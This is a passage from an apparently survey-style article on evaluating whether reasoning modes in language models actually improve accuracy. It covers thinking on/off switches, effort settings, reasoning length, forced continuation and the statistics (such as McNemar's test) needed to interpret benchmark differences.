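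Contamination can hide a benefit of reasoning as well as create a false one. If a model can recall an answer at once, a reasoning trace won't improve its score. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without thinking by their chance of solving a problem at least once within the same total number of tokens. The two did about equally well on MATH-500, but thinking had an advantage on the 2024 AIME and a larger one on the 2025 exam. The newer exam might have required more reasoning, or the models might have remembered less of it. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which favours the second explanation but does not prove it.

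### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

To avoid contamination, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used four puzzles that they could make harder in small steps. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

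Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, allowing up to 64,000 tokens. On easy puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better. Thinking helped on harder ones, but beyond a certain difficulty every model scored zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers interpreted this as a fundamental limit on how these models' reasoning scales.

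Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the test. At about ten tokens per move, a full Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks would not fit within 64,000 tokens, and some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. The River Crossing tests also included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which are impossible to solve, and the scoring program marked models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

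Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a retest by another group, also criticised them. But the collapse remains when those puzzles are excluded. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models mostly began to fail at three pairs, where the puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves.

The length limit does not explain the Tower of Hanoi results either. Most models failed before nine disks, where a solution takes 511 moves, or about 5,100 tokens by Lawsen's estimate. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models had chosen to stop early. That would explain the shorter traces, but the evidence was a quoted example. Counting how many failed responses stopped early and how many contained an illegal move would test this better.

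Asking for a program also changes the task. Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model may be able to write the program from memory without being able to carry out all 32,767 moves for 15 disks. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models the algorithm did not help them. Both results would make sense if the models knew the procedure but made mistakes while following it. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects an error would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven and 0.6% with nine. Accuracy can therefore collapse even if the model's reliability at each step stays the same, although this would not explain why the traces became shorter.

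### Gains that remain after rescoring

Even when a second extractor confirms a gain, the gain may not come from better problem-solving. In a pilot on a general knowledge benchmark, training raised accuracy by 18.0 points when responses were scored with the public extractor, and by 12.4 points with Lyu's fixed extractor. But the fixed extractor found no answer in 45% of the base model's responses and 24% of the trained model's. When it did find an answer, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 55.8% and 56.7%. Most of the 12.4-point gain therefore came from the trained model stating an answer more often. The models had a limit of 1,024 tokens, so a run with a higher limit might show whether the base model had needed more room or had failed to settle on an answer.

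On the 32B pair, nearly all of the reported gain remained after rescoring. The trained model did give more correct answers, but rescoring can't show why. Saved outputs also can't show how switching to code may have helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The code could have given the model useful intermediate results or simply more tokens to compute over. Researchers have to change the conditions and run the model again to find out which.

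## Switching thinking on and off in one model

The simplest new run keeps the model and the questions the same and only switches thinking on or off. Any change in score must then come from the switch or from chance, not from differences between models or question sets. Researchers can deal with chance by counting carefully, but working out what the switch changed is harder.

### Counting the questions that change

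Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, compared the two modes on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The main test was an official exam from April 2025, later than any of the models' training data, with 77 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4 got 76 right with thinking on and 70 with it off. Since every question appears in both runs, the results can be paired:

| | Right with thinking off | Wrong with thinking off |
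|---|---|---|
| Right with thinking on | 70 | 6 |
| Wrong with thinking on | 0 | 1 |

The 71 questions with the same result in both modes don't favour either one, so McNemar's exact test uses only the six that changed. If the switch made no difference, each changed question would be equally likely to favour either mode, like a coin toss. Let b be the number of questions right only with thinking on, c the number right only with it off, and m the smaller of the two. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the switch made no difference:

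p = 2 × Σ (k = 0 to m) C(b + c, k) · 0.5^(b + c)

For b = 6 and c = 0, this gives 2 × 0.5^6 ≈ 0.031. The factor of 2 accounts for equally uneven splits in the other direction. Fisher's exact test, which treats the two runs as unrelated samples of 77 questions, gives about 0.063. GPT-5 answered four questions correctly only with thinking on and none only with it off, so p = 0.125. The paired test cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05 when fewer than six answers change between right and wrong.

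The result for Claude Opus 4 also depended on which run Ku used. For another experiment, Ku sampled the model five times with thinking on, and the first sample got only 72 questions right. Comparing 72 with 70 could not have given a p-value below 0.5, whichever questions had changed.

A larger set of 1,037 questions from ten older tests gives much stronger evidence of a gain from thinking. Claude Opus 4 got 33 questions right only with thinking on and 7 only with it off. For GPT-5 the counts were 38 and 3, and both p-values were below 0.001. The size of the gain is less certain. Ku reports 2.5 points for Claude Opus 4 and 3.4 for GPT-5, but the first samples from the five-sample experiment would give only 1.7 and 1.8. The models may also have seen these older questions in training, which could shrink the gain.

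### Does thinking help logic more than reading?

Ku concluded that thinking helps logical inference more than text comprehension. The evidence comes mostly from the older tests:

| Model and section | Questions | Wrong with thinking off | Right only with thinking on | Right only with thinking off | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, logic | 633 | 38 | 28 | 3 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4, reading | 404 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0.2 |
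| GPT-5, logic | 633 | 30 | 26 | 2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5, reading | 404 | 17 | 12 | 1 | 2.7 |

For Claude Opus 4, the gain in logic was significant (p < 0.001) and the gain in reading was not (p = 1.0). But two separate tests don't show that the gains differ from each other. That needs a test of the difference between them, which the counts in the table make possible. On n questions, the standard error of a paired gain is

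√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For Claude Opus 4, the two gains differ by 3.7 points with a standard error of 1.1, so p is about 0.001. For GPT-5, they differ by 1.1 points with a standard error of 1.2, so there is no evidence of a difference. Each passage has several reading questions, so their errors may cluster, and the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than these standard errors.

Even for Claude Opus 4, the difference in points is hard to interpret because the scores are close to the maximum. With thinking off, the model got only ten reading questions wrong. If thinking had corrected all ten and caused no new errors, the gain would have been 2.5 points, still less than the 3.9 points in logic. On the official exam, both models missed one of the 27 reading questions with thinking off and none with it on. A harder reading test, on which the model's accuracy without thinking was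 the same as in logic, would be a fairer comparison.

Responses with thinking off may also have contained reasoning, because Ku's basic prompt asked for the answer but didn't forbid an explanation. In one example with thinking on, Claude Opus 4 worked through all five options in its trace and again in its visible reply. It could presumably still have written the analysis in the reply with thinking off.

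### Benchmarks with no gain or mixed gains

In *CTO*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) found that turning thinking on made almost no difference on cybersecurity tasks. The benchmark divides 40 hacking challenges into 171 subtasks, and a model had five steps to complete each one. alias3-max, a model from Mayoral-Vilches's own company, solved 97 subtasks with thinking on and 96 with it off. Mistral Large 4 solved 93 in both modes. The two modes had different output limits, and each model had only one attempt per subtask.

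Alias3-max solved one more subtask with thinking on than with it off, but at least seven subtask results must have changed. It completed 17 of the 40 full challenges with thinking on and 13 with it off. To complete four more challenges, it must have solved at least four subtasks that it failed with thinking off. Since the net gain was one, it must also have failed at least three that it solved with thinking off. Mayoral-Vilches did not report how many subtasks changed in each direction, so readers can't run McNemar's test or tell whether thinking did little or had effects that cancelled out.

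In *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), the effect of turning thinking on depended on the kind of question. The benchmark checks a model's claims against simulated worlds in which the correct answer is always known. In simple grid-based worlds, thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions about what it could directly observe, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about cause and effect, such as which tiles a flood would leave passable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern.

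This is surprising because written steps ought to help with a serial task like predicting a series of events. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer trace gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states. They didn't check whether the errors began in the trace, which would have tested this explanation.

In chess, however, thinking reduced GPT-5.5's overall error rate from 48.3% to 0.3% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 33.3% to 24.7%. By default, models had 256 tokens for the answer and about 16,000 more for thinking. With thinking off, the 256-token limit left little room for visible reasoning, so this comparison may be closer than Ku's to one between reasoning and answering directly. The limit may also have cut some answers short. For a third set of tasks, based on computer terminals, Liu and colleagues warn that the unequal limits make the gap an upper bound on the difference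 in capability.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) reports that thinking produced small average gains on 100 common-sense questions, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. GPT-5.4 gained 3.3 points and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 3.0. The changes within the benchmark's 20 categories were much larger. GPT-5.4 gained 26.7 points on questions about social intent and lost 26.7 on questions that invite mistakes in physics. Tang attributes the losses to overthinking.

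These category results are based on very little data. Each category has five questions. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the stated total of 300 responses per model implies three. With three runs, a change of 26.7 points is four responses out of 15. Claude Opus 4.6's largest reported loss, 20 points, could come from a single question that it answered correctly in all three runs without thinking and in none with it. With 20 categories this small, some large swings would probably occur by chance.

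### Small averages and many changed results

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports the changes in both directions. Senthil Kumar ran five Qwen3 models with thinking on and off on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas" or a required number of words. He removed the traces before checking the answers. An answer passed if it followed every instruction.

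| Qwen3 model | Passed, thinking off | Passed, thinking on | Prompts passed only with thinking on | Prompts passed only with thinking off | Prompts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | 45 | 64 | 20.1% |
| 4B | 73.0% | 70.6% | 30 | 43 | 13.5% |
| 8B | 75.0% | 73.8% | 28 | 35 | 11.6% |
| 14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | 26 | 29 | 10.2% |
| 32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | 25 | 37 | 11.5% |

None of the five drops is significant on its own by McNemar's test, with p-values of about 0.09 for the smallest model and 0.8 for the 14B model. All five point the same way, but they aren't independent, since related models answered the same prompts. Four models from another family, Tencent's Hunyuan, changed on 19 to 24% of prompts. Three improved on average and one stayed level.

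A high rate of changed results doesn't by itself show that thinking has large effects in both directions, because many small changes to a prompt can also alter a model's output. When Ku shuffled the answer options on the older LSAT questions, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 switched between right and wrong on 308 of 1,037 questions (30%). Its score hardly changed, because 150 answers became wrong and 158 became right. The changes on IFEval would be stronger evidence of an effect of thinking if they followed a pattern.

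Senthil Kumar sorted the 25 types of instruction into three groups. Thinking improved compliance by 5.3 points on "planning" instructions, which involve counting or coordinating parts of the whole answer. It reduced compliance by 8.5 points on "precision" instructions, which a single slip can break, such as writing only in lower case or ending with an exact phrase. Compliance with the rest changed little. This contrast is partly circular, because Senthil Kumar grouped the instructions partly by whether thinking had helped the Qwen3 models follow them. The Hunyuan models provide a proper test because the groups were already fixed. With thinking on, all four improved on planning instructions, by 10.6 to 20.1 points, and did worse on precision instructions, by 5.3 to 9.6 points.

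Much of the loss in precision seems to come from longer final answers, which have more places for a stray comma. The Qwen3 models' answers were 11 to 67 words longer on average with thinking on. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to between 1.6 and 2.3, while the gain in planning remained at 3.6 to 4.7. This comparison excludes the cases where thinking changed the length most, so the remaining loss may be a biased estimate of thinking's effect at a fixed length.

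Senthil Kumar also looked for signs that the content of the traces mattered, using a search-ranking model to score how relevant each trace was to the instruction. For planning instructions, relevance barely predicted success (a correlation of about 0.02), even though thinking had improved compliance. The model may have written traces on the right topic without following the plan in its answer. But the score measures whether a trace is on topic, so it is weak evidence of whether the plan was good.

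A further experiment took internal values that the model computed while reading the prompt in a run that followed an instruction, and copied them into a run that broke it. At least one such copy restored compliance in 52% of the precision cases and 31% of the planning cases. The lower figure for planning fits the idea that planning gains depend more on what the model computes while writing the trace. However, the two percentages are not directly comparable, because the experiment copied values from thinking-off runs into thinking-on runs for precision and in the opposite direction for planning.

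### Reasoning that continues with thinking off

In most of these comparisons, the models could still reason in their visible replies with thinking off. Qwen3-8B, for example, wrote about 4,060 tokens per response on AIME24. To estimate how much this affects the measured gain, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model three ways: on long reasoning traces only, on direct answers only, and on a mixture of the two with a switch.

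| Model and mode | Tokens per response on MATH-500 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on traces only | 4,341 | 86.7% |
| Mixture, thinking on | 4,539 | 86.1% |
| Mixture, thinking off | 2,971 | 77.4% |
| Trained on direct answers only | 430 | 53.1% |

Turning thinking on or off in the mixed model changed accuracy by 8.7 points, while the two specialised models differed by 33.6 points. The mixed model still wrote about seven times as much as the direct-answer model when its thinking was supposedly off, which probably explains much of the difference between these figures. The larger figure isn't the true effect of reasoning either, because the direct-answer model never trained on the reasoning traces and may have lacked skills that the other models learned from them.

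Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, measured how often six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4, still reasoned before answering at their lowest thinking setting. For five of the models, this setting turned thinking fully off. The researchers tested the setting alone, then added the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." A language model judged whether the text before each answer contained at least one step of inference, and its judgements agreed with human readers' 98.8% of the time.

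| Type of question | Responses with visible inference, switch alone | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62.0% |

The added instruction also reduced accuracy on open-ended questions by an average of about 15 points across the five models. Accuracy on the other two types changed much less. For four models, Lei and colleagues also began the reply themselves with "The answer is" and an open box, and accuracy on the open-ended questions fell from 83.8% to 32.8%. This suggests that visible reasoning accounted for much of the thinking-off score. The full 51-point drop can't be attributed to the missing reasoning, because the forced opening caused some other failures, such as empty or unclosed boxes, and the researchers did not count later corrections.

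How often a model reasons visibly with thinking off also depends on the question's format and subject. Lei and colleagues took numerical multiple-choice questions and rewrote them in two other formats for Qwen3-32B with thinking off. The model's responses contained visible reasoning 37% of the time when it only had to judge whether a proposed answer was correct, 87% when it had the original options, and 90% when it had no options. On multiple-choice questions from a single benchmark, it reasoned visibly in 4% of its responses in the humanities and 60% in science and mathematics.

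Comparisons between subjects are therefore hard to interpret even when the format stays the same. If a model still reasons about mathematics with thinking off but answers history questions directly, the switch removes less reasoning in mathematics, and the measured gain there will be too small. Ku's comparison of logic and reading could have the same problem, because Claude Opus 4 may have reasoned more in its visible replies to one section than to the other. The published scores don't show whether it did.

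### Skipping the trace at the same token budget

Another way to turn thinking off is to give the model a trace that is already finished, so that it goes straight to its written solution. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) used this method, called NoThinking, on models that normally always write a trace. To control for length, the researchers gave the thinking and NoThinking conditions the same token budget. If a model was still writing its trace when the budget ran out, the software closed the trace and had the model give a final answer.

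NoThinking was more accurate than thinking at matched budgets. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that it also achieved a similar pass@k to ordinary thinking with far fewer tokens, but a similar pass@k doesn't mean that a single attempt is equally reliable.

NoThinking removes the trace but leaves the written solution, which can include every step of a calculation, so the result does not show that reasoning is useless. With a small budget, the model may finish a compact solution when it skips thinking, but have to stop partway through its exploration and guess when it thinks. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using a limited number of tokens. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, *AdaptThink* (2025) found that thinking helped notably on hard problems, while skipping it worked as well or better on simple ones. The survey also describes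 models that resumed reasoning after the supposedly finished trace, so even this method does not guarantee that the trace is gone.

### What an on/off difference supports

If a model performs differently with thinking on than with it off, and chance can't explain the difference, that is good evidence that the switch caused it. This may be enough for someone deciding whether to pay for thinking on similar questions. But the measured effect combines everything that changes with the switch, in one model with one prompt and one length limit. It includes any change in how readable the answers are, and any advantage the model has in its "on" mode regardless of what the trace contains.

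If a model scores higher with thinking on, we can credit deliberation only with evidence that the other changes that come with switching it on didn't produce the gain. A lower score doesn't prove that the model reasoned badly, since it may only have written a longer answer. Equal scores don't prove that reasoning is useless, because the model may have reasoned in both conditions.

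## Changing the effort setting or the length of reasoning

A thinking switch lets researchers compare only two conditions, but effort settings and token limits let them compare many. They can then make a dose-response argument. If a model's accuracy climbs as it reasons for longer, the reasoning is probably responsible, just as a drug is probably responsible when patients recover more often the more of it they take.

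Evidence that longer reasoning improves performance is strongest when experimenters assign the length. A reasoning model usually sets its own, and it tends to write more when a question is hard or an attempt is going badly. Even a perfectly controlled curve of performance against length would not show whether extra computation, the written steps or repeated attempts were responsible for the improvement.

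### Harder questions get longer traces

Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, tested Qwen3-235B on date arithmetic, such as finding the date 1,000 days from now, at five levels of difficulty:

| Level | Words per response, thinking on | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 261 | 95.9% | 99.4% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 680 | 95.5% | 97.6% | 2.1 |
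| 3 | 2,486 | 32.2% | 52.5% | 20.3 |
| 4 | 2,844 | 14.6% | 47.8% | 33.1 |
| 5 | 3,336 | 8.7% | 45.4% | 36.7 |

Thinking raised accuracy at every level of difficulty. Within the thinking-on runs, though, accuracy fell from 99% to 45% as responses grew longer, because harder questions led to both longer responses and more mistakes. Someone who saw only those runs might conclude that long reasoning does harm.

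Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking is worthwhile only in a narrow middle range of difficulty. The small gains on the easy levels fit this conclusion, but the results on the hard levels don't. Although accuracy with thinking on leveled off at around 50%, the gain over thinking off was largest on the hardest questions.

Comparing several attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem and still found that longer ones were less accurate. To find out why, it cut responses short at various points and had the model complete them again. For most incorrect responses, the chance of success had already dropped sharply after the first 20% of the text. A model that starts badly may keep writing as it tries to recover, in which case the extra length results from the bad start rather than causing the failure.

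Wang found evidence for this too. For one small Qwen3 model, the correlation between length and correctness was −0.25, but it fell to about zero among pairs of responses that followed the same plan. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer response in such a pair was only 0.5 points less accurate on MATH-500. The content of the extra text did matter, since checking, but not elaboration, was more common in longer responses that succeeded where the shorter one failed. However, pairing responses by plan probably hides one benefit of length, the chance to drop a bad plan for a better one.

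Length also seems to matter only for some questions. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), accuracy barely varied with length on questions that were easy for the model or that it almost never solved. On questions it sometimes solved, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of a correct response. A benchmark's curve of accuracy against length will therefore depend partly on how many of its questions the tested model sometimes solves.

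### Which questions are still unfinished

Researchers can stop the same run at several points instead of relying on natural differences in length. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026), Qwen3-14B answered 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. At each stopping point, the researchers closed the unfinished traces and took the option the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. Runs that had already finished kept their answers.

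| Limit (tokens) | Runs still unfinished | Accuracy on unfinished runs | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| 512 | 80.6% | 52.4% | 60.0% |
| 2,048 | 31.0% | 50.3% | 70.8% |
| 8,192 | 5.8% | 51.7% | 76.6% |

Accuracy on all questions rose by 26 points, while accuracy on the unfinished runs stayed flat. This is a survival effect, because easier questions leave the unfinished group as the model completes them. By 8,192 tokens, only 29 of the 500 were still unfinished. Someone who looked only at the unfinished runs would see no benefit from reasoning.

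The rise in the last column can't come from differences in difficulty, because the questions are the same at every limit. It could still come from either extra computation or the content of the trace. To separate these, Carlon and colleagues replaced each shortened trace with other text containing the same number of tokens. The results below pool several limits and two benchmarks:

| Text before the forced answer | Qwen3-14B | gpt-oss-20b |
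|---|---|---|
| The original trace | 52% | 39% |
| The same tokens in shuffled order | 43% | 33% |
| Random tokens | 39% | 31% |
| A trace from another question | 34% | 21% |

All four conditions gave the model the same number of positions to compute over, so that number alone cannot explain the advantage of the original trace. The size of the advantage depends on the baseline. A trace from another question did worse than random tokens, which suggests that it misled the model. Random tokens are therefore probably the fairer baseline, and the original trace beat them by 8 to 13 points. Even that gap could overstate the advantage if random tokens also do some harm.

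### What an effort setting changes

Stopping a run early differs from choosing a lower effort setting. Carlon and colleagues compared the two in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight OpenAI models with low, medium and high effort settings. They let the model finish a question at low or medium effort and counted the tokens it used. Then they cut a high-effort run on the same question to that length and took an answer from what remained. If the high-effort run had finished within that length, they used its whole trace. One of the benchmarks was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

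| Model and benchmark | Low effort, finished | High effort, same length | Medium effort, finished | High effort, same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA Diamond | 55.9% | 41.4% | 64.9% | 47.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MMLU-Pro | 64.2% | 43.3% | 72.4% | 54.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 65.0% | 41.4% | 68.5% | 44.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Pro | 75.5% | 49.2% | 79.1% | 54.9% |

The lower setting scored higher in every comparison, by 14.5 to 26.3 points. In separate runs with no reasoning, the same models scored 38.9% to 48.4% on these benchmarks. With high-effort reasoning cut to the length of a low-effort trace, they scored at most 2.5 points higher than with no reasoning. The opening of a high-effort trace therefore seems to contribute very little to the answer until the model has written more.

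This doesn't mean that low effort produces better reasoning token for token, because at the matched length the lower-effort run has always finished and the high-effort run almost never has. To see how much finishing mattered, Carlon and colleagues stopped all the runs at 512 tokens instead. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond, low effort then led high effort by 19.0 points. In 74% of the pairs, only the low-effort run had finished, and these pairs contributed 15.8 of those points. Pairs in which neither run had finished contributed the other 3.2. Across all eight comparisons, pairs of unfinished runs contributed between −1.0 and 3.2 points, and the difference in accuracy within these pairs was never clearly distinguishable from zero.

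So most of the advantage at 512 tokens comes from finishing earlier. But a model might finish earlier because it takes a more direct route, and some evidence supports this. In their first 256 tokens, low-effort traces from gpt-oss-20b had more digits and mathematical operators, and fewer phrases that introduced an alternative approach. A simple text classifier could identify the effort setting from the first 64 tokens with 70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The effort setting therefore changes how the reasoning begins as well as how long it continues. High effort can also be more accurate if the model has time to finish, so a ranking of effort settings may reverse when the deadline changes.

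Asking for a certain length in the prompt is a separate intervention. Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B how many tokens it could use, and asked it to choose a suitable strategy and answer once it had enough evidence. Its median trace on MMLU-Pro was 885 tokens when the stated limit was 512 and 905 when it was 16,384, compared with 1,094 without the instruction. A curve plotted against the requested length would have covered a 32-fold range, even though the actual length hardly changed. At the same stopping points, the instruction changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +2.0 points.

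An instruction to reason very concisely and reach a usable answer quickly had a larger effect, raising accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. More runs had finished by then, but accuracy also rose by 2.7 points among pairs in which neither run had finished. In this case, the instruction seems to have improved the unfinished reasoning as well as shortening it.

### When more effort does not help

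On questions that mainly require recall, accuracy often changes little as reasoning gets longer. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 models without access to outside sources on three factual benchmarks. OpenAI's o4-mini produced more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. On a benchmark that requires combining several facts, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort, but nothing more at high effort.

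Accuracy alone did not show a large change in how often some models declined to answer. Zhao and colleagues told most of the models to answer only when sure. On one benchmark, higher effort raised gpt-oss-20b's rate of wrong answers by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at lower effort. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers at higher effort, mostly because it declined more often. An effort setting can therefore affect how willing a model is to guess, which on some benchmarks would change the score without any change in what the model can recall.

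Zhao and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Someone's birthday can't be deduced from general principles, so if a model's weights contain no information about it, further computation can't supply any. This limits the model's accuracy, but a short answer may fall short of that limit. If the model has stored the fact but fails to retrieve it at once, reasoning could still help. Zhao and colleagues note that turning thinking on can still improve accuracy on these tasks. If accuracy then stays flat from low to high effort, that may only mean that the useful reasoning was already done at low effort.

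FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* found a similar pattern in web research, using more than 150 tasks such as finding datasets and verifying facts. When effort was raised from low to high, GPT-5's score fell from 49.6% to 48.1% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 49.9% to 47.9%. Claude 4.5 Opus stayed at about 55%, and Claude 4.6 Opus rose from 53.1% to 55.0%. With 150 tasks, even the largest of these changes amounts to only about three tasks, so the results are better evidence that high effort brought no large benefit than that it did harm. FutureSearch suggests that the models second-guessed good findings and pursued marginal sources, but the scores don't test this explanation.

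Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence of harm in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They designed tasks on which longer reasoning might lower accuracy. In one, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant statements about probability, and must say how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time without reasoning, but only 85 to 90% of the time with the longest traces. On ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

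Gema and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length by requesting different amounts of reasoning, and also by sampling five responses per question with no stated budget and ranking them by length. The two methods often gave different results. On questions with five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest when no budget was stated, but requesting more reasoning produced no such drop. On logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4 did steadily worse in its longer responses when no budget was stated, but as the requested budget increased, its accuracy rose, fell and then recovered.

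Gema and colleagues suggest that models manage their reasoning less well on their own than under an outside budget. But a model may also write more because it is confused, as in *Re²*, and then length would predict errors without causing them. Gema and colleagues' reading of the puzzle traces is consistent with this, since they found the shortest traces systematic and the longest full of second-guessing.

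The drop for Claude Opus 4 on the fruit question is harder to dismiss, because it also appeared when the researchers set the reasoning budget. But the prompts for more reasoning included words such as "think harder" and "ultrathink", and on a trivial question that wording could itself suggest a trick.

Another of their tasks suggests how longer reasoning can mislead. Claude Opus 4 had to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor in the real data, with a correlation of 0.73. As the reasoning budget grew, the model's predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Including 16 worked examples in the prompt largely prevented this. The amount of computation alone would not explain why the errors took this form, so the content of the reasoning probably mattered.

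### Does longer reasoning just widen the spread of answers?

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Thinking More always Help?* that some gains from longer reasoning are an illusion. They used three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends its reasoning trace, they replaced it with "Wait" and made the model continue. On GSM8K, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens.

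Their explanation is that extra thinking makes the model's answers more varied. Imagine a darts player whose throws all land slightly to the left of the target. A small tremor would make some of them hit, but a large one would scatter them across the wall. Ghosal and colleagues express this with two bell curves, one for the answers and one for the reward:

expected reward = 1/√(2π(s² + w²)) · exp(−d² / (2(s² + w²)))

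Here d is the distance between the average answer and the best one, s is the spread of the answers, and w is the width of the region that earns a reward. With d = 2 and w = 1, the expected reward is 0.072 for a spread of 0.5, 0.121 for a spread of 1.73 and 0.086 for a spread of 4. The expected reward is highest when s² = d² − w². If d is smaller than w, the average answer is already close enough to the best one that any extra spread lowers the expected reward.

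Ghosal and colleagues tested the idea by sampling several final answers after each added "Wait" and measuring their entropy, which is higher when the answers vary more. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. This fits the later decline in accuracy well, since a model whose answers vary widely will often be wrong.

Extra spread explains the early gain less well. If a model always gets 82 of 100 questions right and one answer in ten then changes at random, it would lose about eight correct answers and gain at most two. For extra spread to raise accuracy from 82.2% to 87.3%, it would have to occur mainly on questions that the model was getting wrong. But a model that revises its wrong answers more often than its right ones has improved its reasoning in a useful sense. The average entropy doesn't show which questions' answers became more varied,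 so it can't establish whether extra spread caused the gain.

Ghosal and colleagues also spent about 16,000 tokens on separate attempts and took the most common answer. For the smallest model on GSM8K, this raised accuracy by 10.1 points over ordinary thinking, while repeatedly adding "Wait" lowered it by 11.8 points. Separate attempts were a better use of the tokens, but the comparison does not show that the early gain from "Wait" came from spread.

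### Forced continuation and trained effort

Adding "Wait" when a model is about to stop lengthens the trace, but it also suggests that something is wrong, so it may prompt the model to abandon a correct answer. Ghosal and colleagues got shorter traces than usual by cutting them off, so the full curve combines two different interventions. A decline after many forced continuations doesn't imply that a high effort setting would cause one too, because developers train models to reason and stop at each setting.

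Carlon and colleagues took Qwen3-14B traces that had led to wrong answers, cut them short, and either asked for an immediate answer or let the model continue reasoning without adding "Wait". Immediate answers were right 20 to 30% of the time, depending on the benchmark and where the trace was cut. Continuing from the same point raised this by 5 to 10 percentage points, though the model often returned to its original wrong answer.

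Runs that end naturally also tend to settle firmly on one answer, even a wrong one. When gpt-oss models finished a low- or medium-effort run with a wrong answer, they gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in at least 80% of cases. When high-effort runs were cut to the same length and gave a wrong answer, this happened in at most 25% of cases. Reaching a natural end seems to narrow the range of answers, whereas Ghosal and colleagues found that forcing a model past that point widened it.

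Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors were across at least 30 runs per question. They split the total error into bias, which comes from repeating the same mistake, and variance, which comes from giving different answers. When they divided the runs on each science question at the median length, variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer runs, although accuracy was similar. But larger reasoning budgets reduced that share. If larger budgets also reduced total error, as they often do on such questions, the amount of variance must have fallen too, which is the opposite of what the spread account predicts.

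The two studies measured different things, since Hägele and colleagues compared complete runs while Ghosal and colleagues sampled answers after a single trace. A direct test would sample many complete runs at each trained effort level and compare the most common answer to each question across levels. If higher effort only made the answers more varied, the most common answer should rarely change from wrong to right.

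## Replacing reasoning with meaningless text of equal length

Changing the length of a trace changes the computation and the content together. Researchers can instead keep the amount of text about the same and remove its meaning, by putting filler tokens such as a row of dots where the trace would have been. This is a compute-matched control. If the model does as well with dots as with a trace, the gain did not depend on what the trace said. If it does only partly as well, one can calculate how much of the gain survived:

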